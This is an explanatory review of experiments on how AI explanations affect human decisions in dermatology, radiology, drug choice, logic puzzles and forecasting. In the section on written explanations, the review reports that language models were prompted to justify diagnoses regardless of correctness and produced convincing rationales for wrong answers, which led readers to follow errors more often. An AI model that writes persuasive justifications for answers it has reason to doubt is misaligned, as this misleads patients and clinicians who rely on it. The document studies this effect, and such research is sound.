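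The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The 2.8-point difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an extra image classified correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. More experienced dermatologists gained about as much as the others.

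The eye tracking suggests that the dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the model. With explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. The pattern was similar without explanations (19.6 and 14.2), so the explanations may not have caused the extra scrutiny.

Everyone saw the images without explanations first, so some of the improvement in the second round could have come from practice or from a second look. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember individual images, citing research on radiologists, but a group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much improvement occurs without explanations. The dermatologists also agreed with the model slightly more often in the second round (in 658 of 753 recorded cases, compared with 644 in the first), so some of the gain may have come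 from following a fairly accurate model more closely.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. It showed participants every feature the model had detected, including doubtful ones, whereas the later experiment showed only the one with the highest confidence. The difference in results is consistent with the idea that an explanation should be quick to check, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

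*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. Of the 34 that directly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. In 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust, clinicians reported greater trust.

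But a study can report an improvement without showing that the explanation caused it. In one experiment included in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The further gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant. In the only study that tested explanations in real time during patient care, 45 emergency doctors saw predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

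The quality of the evidence is also poor. About two thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the model was wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one study that found harm, the researchers deliberately included cases that the model had misclassified, and clinicians followed the model on 86% of them. Both of the designs that helped were intended to reduce overreliance, one of them by presenting contrasting arguments.

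### The average effect across experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people had to choose between categories. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

standardised difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of people's accuracy

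If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

People who had a model's answers and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52, or about 5 points in this example. They did better than people who saw only the model's answers by just 0.09, or about 1 point, so most of the benefit came from the answers. Schemmer and colleagues found similar differences in a smaller set of nine articles, 0.59 and 0.07, and the second was not statistically significant.

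Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, looking at problems such as unclear randomisation and participants dropped from the analysis.

| Comparison | Low risk of bias | Some concerns | High risk of bias | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against no help | 0.62 | 0.37 | No studies | 0.52 |
| Explanations against the model's answers alone | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The weaker studies reported larger gains from adding explanations. The gain was not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and leaving out studies with a high risk reduced the overall gain to 0.07 (p = 0.06). The comparison with people who had no help did not show this pattern, so the benefit of having a model's answers doesn't seem to depend on weak studies.

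The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average gain over the model's answers alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. A designer therefore has little reason to expect that replacing heat maps with similar cases would by itself improve decisions.

Explanations could still help a lot on a few tasks even if their average effect is close to zero. Haag did not sort the studies by how easily people could check the explanations, so the analysis can't test whether explanations help more when they are easier to check. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies in the effect of adding explanations. The comparison group included both people who saw only the model's answer and people who also saw a confidence score. Since confidence scores sometimes improve decisions on their own, explanations might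 add even less to a display that already includes a score.

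## Written explanations from language models

A heat map takes some effort to interpret. A language model can instead explain a diagnosis in a few sentences of ordinary English, and it can do so for any diagnosis it receives, including a wrong one. People may find such text easier to believe than a heat map for reasons unrelated to whether the diagnosis is right.

### How a wrong answer gets a good rationale

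In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier diagnosed each photograph and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, and told it to give a lay reader the reasons for that diagnosis in a few bullet points. They used the same instructions when the diagnosis was wrong. The explanations therefore justified the diagnosis after it was made, and did not describe how the classifier had reached it.

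Such a justification is easy to write because many spots have some features of a melanoma and some of a mole. Suppose a mole is slightly lopsided but a single shade of brown. A model instructed to defend either diagnosis can cite the mismatched halves for "melanoma" or the even colour for "mole", and both sentences would be true and equally well written. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but when the diagnosis was wrong, the explanations often cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out.

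People who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge, so the quality of a human adviser's explanation gives some indication of whether the advice is right. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Graeber and colleagues (2024) in which such signs helped listeners judge a speaker's accuracy. Readers used to judging people this way may do the same with a language model, but its wrong answers can be just as fluent as its right ones.

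How far a convincing rationale should raise a reader's belief depends on how much more often right answers come with one:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with a convincing rationale ÷ share of wrong answers with a convincing rationale)

Suppose a model that advises patients is right 73% of the time. If 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones come with a convincing rationale, the fraction is 90/90, or 1, and a patient who reads such a rationale should still put the chance that the answer is right at 73%. If a second model differs only in that 45% of its wrong answers come with a convincing rationale, the fraction is 90/45, or 2, and the chance rises to 84%. A patient who trusts convincing rationales from the first model as much as those from the second will follow too much wrong advice.

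The fraction of wrong rationales that seem convincing also depends on the reader. A dermatologist might spot the errors in half of the wrong rationales that convince a patient, so the same text could be useful evidence to the dermatologist even if it is worthless to the patient.

### Lay people followed the text in both directions

*Nature Medicine* published the experiment by Xu and colleagues in August 2026. The table shows how each display changed the accuracy of the 623 lay people, compared with judging without the model. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures from the published version for the written explanation, and the same 14.6-point loss for the verdict alone.

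| Display | Model right | Model wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

With the written explanation, the gain was about 1.6 times as large as with the verdict and score, and the loss was about 1.4 times as large. This is roughly what one would expect if the text made people follow the model more often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

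The average changes favour the written explanation because the model was right on 10 of the 12 photographs. Let p be the share of photographs the model gets right. If the effects in the table stay constant, the text beats the verdict and score when:

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) > 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

This simplifies to 4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), so p must be above about 58%.

| Model's accuracy | Change with verdict and score | Change with written explanation |
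|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| 58% | −1.1 points | −1.1 points |
| 75% | +2.8 points | +4.8 points |
| 83% | +4.7 points | +7.7 points |

When the model is right 58% of the time, people do slightly worse with either display than with no model. The written explanation starts to help when the model is right about 61% of the time, and the verdict and score at about 63%. On these figures, any model accurate enough to be worth showing with only a verdict and score would help more, on average, with a written explanation.

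But the average gives every mistake equal weight. If mistakes caused by wrong advice were twice as serious as those prevented by right advice, the text would be better than the verdict alone only if the model's accuracy was above 73%. The effects would probably also vary with the model's accuracy, since people who often saw it fail might follow it less. The estimates are uncertain too, because each person saw only two photographs that the model got wrong. The extra loss with the text was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the four displays were not.

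Lay people were also poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness, though they often disagreed with one another. When the model was right but its explanation was poor, people who saw text did about 12 points better than people who saw heat maps and about 9 points better than people who saw similar images. They seem to have accepted weak written reasons more readily than weak pictures, which helped them here because the model was right. When the model was wrong, the text made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

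### Why doctors seemed harder to mislead

The 153 primary care doctors in the experiment had a much harder task than the lay people. They saw photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The task covered 34 conditions. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the model and about 21 percentage points more often with it. The gain was 25.8 points with the verdict and confidence score and 17.7 points with the written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

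Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against it, whereas lay people may use the same reasons to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The lay people started from about 70% accuracy, so their accuracy could drop a lot. Doctors who were right 11.5% of the time could lose at most 11.5 points, even if they copied every wrong diagnosis. Accuracy that stays low when the model is wrong could mean that doctors resisted its mistakes, or that they would have been wrong anyway.

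Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same task, and the students deferred to the model more than the doctors did. The researchers classified participants as deferential if they got every case wrong that the model got wrong. But someone who is right on 11.5% of cases would miss two given cases 78% of the time without looking at the model at all. The measure therefore counts many people as deferential because the cases were hard for them, and would count more students than doctors if the students knew less. Given this measure, it is also unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

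The written explanations did help doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for doctors with written explanations and 0.08 for doctors without the model. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist, so the explanations could be useful even if they don't improve her diagnoses.

### Seeing the model's verdict first

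Some participants judged alone first, and others saw the model's output first. After both rounds, the two groups' accuracy differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2 points among doctors. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that seeing the model first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Xu's department, similarly reports that the order mattered almost as much as the person's expertise. The main evidence for this is the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, this share was about 8 percentage points higher when the model came first, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. Among doctors with written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, but there were only about 19 doctors for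 each combination of display and order, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

The comparison is also uneven because only the people who had judged first could still see the model's output in the final round. The experiment is therefore a poor basis for the researchers' recommendation that doctors always commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

### Adding a rationale to a probability

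If a written explanation makes people too sure, stating the model's uncertainty beside it might make them more cautious. Khanna and colleagues tested this with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years of training. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and could then divide the points again. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

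The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four displays. Half saw a single recommended drug, and half saw the AI's two leading drugs with probabilities. Within each half, some students also saw a written explanation. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a probability of 70% and fenofibrate 30%, and the explanation described the strengths of each drug before giving priority to atorvastatin's class.

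The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right drug after the advice.

| Advice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Both kinds together | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations added 3.3 points on average.

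The effects were largest among students who initially disagreed with the AI. An explanation raised the final probability of the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student had started with the wrong drug and the AI was right. It lowered that probability from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student had started with the right drug and the AI was wrong.

### A model of the persuasion

Khanna and colleagues describe this with a model of how a student updates her beliefs. The model assumes that when the AI is wrong, it is equally likely to recommend any of the other four drugs. A student who knows the AI's accuracy should then use this rule:

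odds on the recommended drug after the advice = odds before × 4 × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

The AI's advice is 73% accurate, so a recommendation multiplies the odds that the recommended answer is correct by about 10.8. A student who first gave atorvastatin a 30% chance of being correct should raise that to 82% if the AI recommends it.

An explanation multiplies the odds again by e^(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly the student responds to good explanations. If this factor is 2, atorvastatin rises to 90% instead of 82%. This helps if atorvastatin is the right drug, but if it is wrong, the other four drugs, one of which is right, total only 10% instead of 18%.

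The model assumes that q is the same on average for right and wrong advice. The experiment does not test this directly, because nobody rated how persuasive the explanations were. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports only that the AI's right and wrong explanations did not differ significantly in the richness of their content, such as hesitations and direct addresses to the reader. A medical student could still notice that one explanation had overlooked a test result.

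The researchers also ran the updating rule backwards to find how accurate a student must have thought the AI was, given how far she moved. For example, moving from 30% to 85% implies an accuracy of 77%. (The paper's own illustration puts it at about 85%, which does not follow from its formula.)

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy when the AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
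| Implied accuracy when the AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper emphasises that students treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. But the gap was 10.9 points even without explanations, so explanations added only 4.3. Some of the excess may also be reasonable, because the AI was probably right on more than 73% of the easier questions, and a student who recognised an easy question had good reason to move further towards the AI's answer.

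The explanations raised implied accuracy by similar amounts for right and wrong advice, which fits the assumption that they are equally persuasive for both. The gap between right and wrong advice was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them. By this measure, students told right advice from wrong about as well with an explanation as without one.

Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. They used a different measure, the total distance students' beliefs moved, and found that explanations increased it more for wrong advice than for right advice. But students who already agreed with the AI had little room to move, and students presumably agreed with it more often when it was right, so total movement is a poor measure of this ability.

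### Did the explanation remove the doubt?

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if probabilities were also shown and by 3.1 points if they weren't. Khanna and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that a student who sees "70%" alone may stay sceptical, but a persuasive explanation of why the AI chose that drug makes the student wrongly certain despite the stated doubt.

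Explanations did not seem to remove the doubt completely. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities with an explanation gave the right drug 11.6% of the time, compared with 7.3% for students who saw a single drug with an explanation and 10.4% for those who saw a single drug without one. Explanations reduced the advantage of probabilities in these cases from 7.8 percentage points to 4.3.

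The claim that explanations do more harm beside probabilities than beside a single drug is also uncertain. The two reductions in the probability of the right drug differ by 3.5 points, and the standard errors in the paper imply a standard error of about 3.2 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The reductions were closer still in relative terms, at 36% with probabilities and 30% with a single drug, where the probability was lower to begin with.

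Students who were shown probabilities also saw a second drug, which was sometimes the right one. This is a simpler reason why they did better when the AI was wrong. The updating model treats the two formats as equally informative, but a student who sees only "atorvastatin" does not learn that fenofibrate was the AI's second choice.

The AI's confidence scores were of little use for spotting its mistakes. When its confidence was above a threshold chosen by the researchers, the AI was right 74.4% of the time, barely more than its overall rate. An experiment with better confidence scores might therefore give a different result.

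### What the money figures add

The measured effects come from students answering exam questions. Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining every answer would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and explaining only to less competent users $2.59 billion. They calculated these figures by multiplying the gain in accuracy by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per diagnostic error.

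These numbers are not findings of the experiment. The students chose drugs rather than making diagnoses, and the 3.3-point gain is an increase in the average probability they gave to the right drug, not a reduction of 3.3 errors per 100 patients. The stated amount is also a hundred times too small, since multiplying 3.3% by 500 million and $11,000 gives about $182 billion. It is also unclear which of the two policies is better, because their estimated gains of 3.3 and 4.7 points have standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1.

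The earlier version of the paper gives different results for the same 257 students and 3,855 decisions, with a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. It puts the average gain at 3.2 points, although its figures imply about 1.9. It also reports the loss of 14.4 points for students who were uncertain at the start, while the later version reports it for students who started with the right drug. Both versions find that explanations strengthened the effect of both good and bad advice, but the exact sizes deserve little weight.

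### Picture puzzles and verbal arguments

A wrong rationale should be less convincing if readers can easily compare it with the problem. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles, in which the student chose the panel missing from a three-by-three grid of shapes, with verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation. These averages combine written explanations and heat maps, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy.

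In the next two experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave each group of 20 students a different display for ten difficult problems. The AI got six of the ten right. They measured recovery, the share of the problems the AI got wrong that the student got right.

| Problem | Display with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
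| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students shown probabilities recovered from more than twice as many mistakes as students shown written explanations. An earlier version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppressed recovery. The revised version withdraws that conclusion because the overall difference in recovery between displays was not statistically significant (p = .055). The earlier version had reported the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two was probably an error. This experiment doesn't establish that the written explanations caused the gap, but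 the gap is large enough to be worth testing in a larger experiment.

Accuracy on the visual puzzles is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those who also saw written explanations and 60.5% for those who also saw probabilities. Neither addition improved accuracy significantly over the answer alone. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, so only the group with probabilities matched it.

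On the verbal questions, students with written explanations were better both at accepting right answers and at rejecting wrong ones. Recovery from wrong answers was highest in this group, although the text should have made it harder if right and wrong rationales had been equally persuasive. The account based on the effort of checking predicts that written explanations should help here, because a student can compare the argument with the wording of the question. Turning a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture takes more work. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that text suits problems already in words.

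Other differences could also explain the contrast. The two tasks used different AI outputs, and the probabilities differed in quality. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread the probability across several answers. On the verbal questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which would give a student little warning of the error.

The result for verbal logic also differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, who used questions from the same test and found that explanations did not help significantly more than a confidence score. Cohen and colleagues' groups were small, but explanations produced a large gain of 24 points over the answer alone. The AI's explanations also did better than those by human experts, so the result may depend on how the text was written. No group answered the verbal questions without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the 72.5% the students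 could have achieved on their own.

### Steps or a list of alternatives

The form of the text can matter even for specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without a language model. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for and against each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. Radiologists in every group typed their own diagnosis.

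In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for several years had a mass in that eye and others in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step output included this diagnosis and linked it to her long history of blindness. The list of five diagnoses had "metastatic carcinoma" at the top and did not include melanoma.

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
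|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% (top diagnosis) | +2.5 points |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step text was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step output 30.4% of the time and the top diagnosis on a list of five 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

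There is no sign, however, that the steps exposed more mistakes than the short answer did. Radiologists followed wrong short answers 30.6% of the time when the brief explanation was also wrong, almost exactly the same rate as with the steps. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error, radiologists who saw the steps followed the diagnosis somewhat more often than those who saw the short answer (94.0% against 81.2%).

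The doctors who saw the steps also received better advice. Asking GPT-4 to explain step by step produced the right diagnosis on one more case than asking for a short answer, and on three more than taking the top diagnosis from its list. An analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured the steps. But when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage disappeared. Doctors' accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, compared with 77.6% without AI. This check has less power to detect a benefit because it leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer. Still, it suggests that much of the 12-point gain came from better diagnoses. A hospital could obtain these by asking the model to reason step by step, whether or not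 its doctors read the steps.

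## Ambiguous cases and noisy outcomes

The radiologists' cases had known diagnoses, so the researchers could tell when a doctor was wrong to follow GPT-4. In everyday use, this is often unclear. The case may be hard to read, the outcome may depend partly on chance, or nobody may know how accurate the model is. People use the word "uncertainty" for all three problems, but they require different responses.

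| What is unclear | Example | What a sensible user does |
|---|---|---|
| The case | A mole with some signs of melanoma | Compares her own chance of being right on such cases with the model's, and gets more evidence if both are low |
| The outcome | Tomorrow's bread sales | Acts on the best forecast and judges the model over many days |
| The model's accuracy | A new model with few test results | Uses her best estimate of its accuracy and revises that estimate as results come in |

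Ambiguous cases and noisy outcomes can occur separately. A photograph of a mole may be unclear even though a biopsy can settle what the mole is. A shop manager may know exactly how bread sales vary and still be unable to predict tomorrow's sales.

### When the evidence fits more than one answer

A person who can't decide between two answers is less likely than usual to be right. This gives her more reason to follow a model, unless the model's accuracy drops just as much on the same cases. But she is also less able to notice when the model is wrong.

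Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested whether explanations help with such cases. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They classified nine biographies alone and then 19 with a model's answer shown. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the model's answer. The model was right on 14 of the 19, but participants were not told how accurate it was.

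The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how far people disagreed about it when they worked alone:

difficulty = 1 − (share of people who chose the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

A biography's difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession, 0.5 if 60% of people do, and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The experiment used 14 biographies that the model got wrong, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66. Each participant saw five of them with the model's answers.

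People accepted wrong answers much more often when the biography was difficult. Explanations reduced this overreliance when biographies were easy, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer at a difficulty of 0.1 were about 2.4 times as high without explanations as with them. The odds were equal at a difficulty of about 0.5. At 0.66 they were about 30% lower without explanations, so explanations may have made overreliance worse on the hardest biographies.

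The evidence for harm is weak, because few of the biographies were that difficult. The effect of explanations on agreement with the model varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). On the hardest biographies, people were about equally accurate with and without explanations. Any extra agreement with the model on these biographies would mostly have replaced one wrong answer with another.

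In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations were most useful on the hardest problems. Mazes probably differ from biographies in this respect because a large maze takes more work to solve, but a route through a wall is still plainly wrong. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one; it is difficult because more than one answer is plausible. If the model highlights "university", a reader can see why it predicted "professor", but she still doesn't know whether the person is mainly a surgeon who also teaches.

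Doctors probably most want help with unclear cases, where this kind of explanation helped least. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving people information about the decision itself, such as relevant medical literature, or helping them compare several hypotheses without recommending one.

### Saying "I don't know"

A person facing a hard case can also decline to answer. If declining brings no gain or loss, answering is worthwhile when:

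chance of being right × gain from a right answer > chance of being wrong × loss from a wrong answer

If the gain and the loss are equal, she should answer when she is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains, she should answer only when she is more than 80% sure.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to AI changes whether people answer a question or decline to. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The questions had clear answers, so they were hard because people lacked knowledge, not because the evidence was ambiguous.

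Some participants had no AI. The others could ask for a language model's answer to each question in the first four experiments, and saw it automatically in the fifth. The researchers chose questions about details so minor that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with access to AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added a condition in which a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" earned nothing.

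| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. Having money at stake made them somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, for example, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.3 without. Judging from the table, people with AI in that experiment still lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

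The researchers used wrong advice to rule out the possibility that people gave fewer "I don't know" answers simply because they were sensibly following good advice. The fall in these answers therefore shows that people often failed to notice that the advice was wrong, and that they became more willing to answer without having better information.

The study does not show that participants were unreasonable to follow the advice, since they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and they may have had good experiences with AI on other questions. When the researchers tried three more advanced models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The loss of accuracy in the table is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects people's accuracy in ordinary use. Marcoccia and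 colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right, in which case the fall would often be an improvement.

People may require the same certainty before answering with AI as without it, but wrongly believe they have it. This account fits the data and is simpler than the researchers' suggestion that an available answer lowers the certainty people require. In the third experiment, average confidence with money at stake was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Someone who is 74% sure should answer under those payments, but people with AI were too sure, since they were right on only 17% of the questions. When no money was at stake, a wrong answer cost nothing, so people had little reason to decline.

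A designer could instead have the model withhold its answer in some cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that advised on all of a series of personal finance decisions with one that advised on only some. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

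Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgement, which seems to fall for confident users when the AI gives advice less often. They withheld advice at random so that its quality would be the same for both groups. A real system would withhold advice on the cases it was likely to get wrong, so all users would have reason to accept more of the advice it did give.

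### Why one bad outcome is weak evidence

When an outcome depends on chance, a good forecast can miss by more than a poor one. Suppose a shop is equally likely to sell any number of loaves from 50 to 950. One model predicts 500 every day, which is the true average, and another predicts 600. The better model misses by an average of 225 loaves and the worse one by 236, but the worse model is closer whenever sales are above 550, which happens on 44% of days.

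A manager who has no idea which model is better should therefore learn very little from one day's results. If one model comes closer to the outcome that day, the chance that it is the better one rises only from 50% to 56%. Even after 30 days, there is about a one in five chance that the worse model has been closer more often.

If sales instead vary only from 450 to 550, the model that predicts 600 is never closer, so a single day is enough to identify the better model. An error of 200 loaves would be strong evidence against a model here, but ordinary at the first shop.

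### People's preference for near-perfect forecasts

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine experiments with 4,820 people, who were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes some of these experiments, in which participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's on tasks with different amounts of chance. The algorithm always used the best available strategy, but perfect forecasts were rarer when chance played a larger part. Participants then chose their own forecasts more often, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

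The researchers' explanation is diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. A simple formula has this property:

felt penalty = error^α, with α between 0 and 1

If α = 0.5, the felt penalty is the square root of the error. In a predictable task, an algorithm might miss by 1 and a person by 4, giving felt penalties of 1 and 2. In an unpredictable task, they might miss by 100 and 103, giving felt penalties of 10 and about 10.15. The algorithm is 3 units closer in both tasks, but the difference in felt penalty falls from 1 to about 0.15.

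The same formula favours erratic forecasters. An algorithm that always misses by 4 has a felt penalty of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but an average felt penalty of only 1.6. People who believe their own forecasts are more likely to be exactly right may therefore keep using them, even while accepting that the algorithm is more accurate on average.

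*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further experiments testing this idea. In one, 502 people watched two models make nine predictions each and then chose one to determine their bonus. The first model was exactly right six times and missed by 3, 7 and 11 on the other three. The second was never exactly right, but none of its misses was as large as 11. The bonus started at $1.21 and fell by 1 cent for each unit of squared error, so large misses reduced it most. The expected bonus was about $1.01 with the first model and $1.07 with the second, yet 87% of people chose the first.

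This is weaker evidence of a preference for perfection than it seems. The first model missed by 2.3 units on average and the second by 3.2, so anyone who wanted the smaller average miss would also have chosen the first. People also may not have realised that the second model paid 6 cents more, since working that out required squaring the errors. The result still shows that people can prefer a model that earns them less, and that a model trained to minimise squared error may not give users the forecasts they want.

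### An ordering task with the opposite result

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, found that people used an AI more when outcomes were less predictable. Their 609 participants managed an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. This is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

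The best order usually differs from the average demand. Suppose a loaf costs $1 and sells for $4, and unsold loaves are worthless. An extra loaf gains $3 if it sells and loses $1 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering if its chance of selling is above 25%. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 950, the manager should order 725 loaves, because demand exceeds that on a quarter of days. That order is still right even if demand turns out to be only 200 and she throws away 525 loaves.

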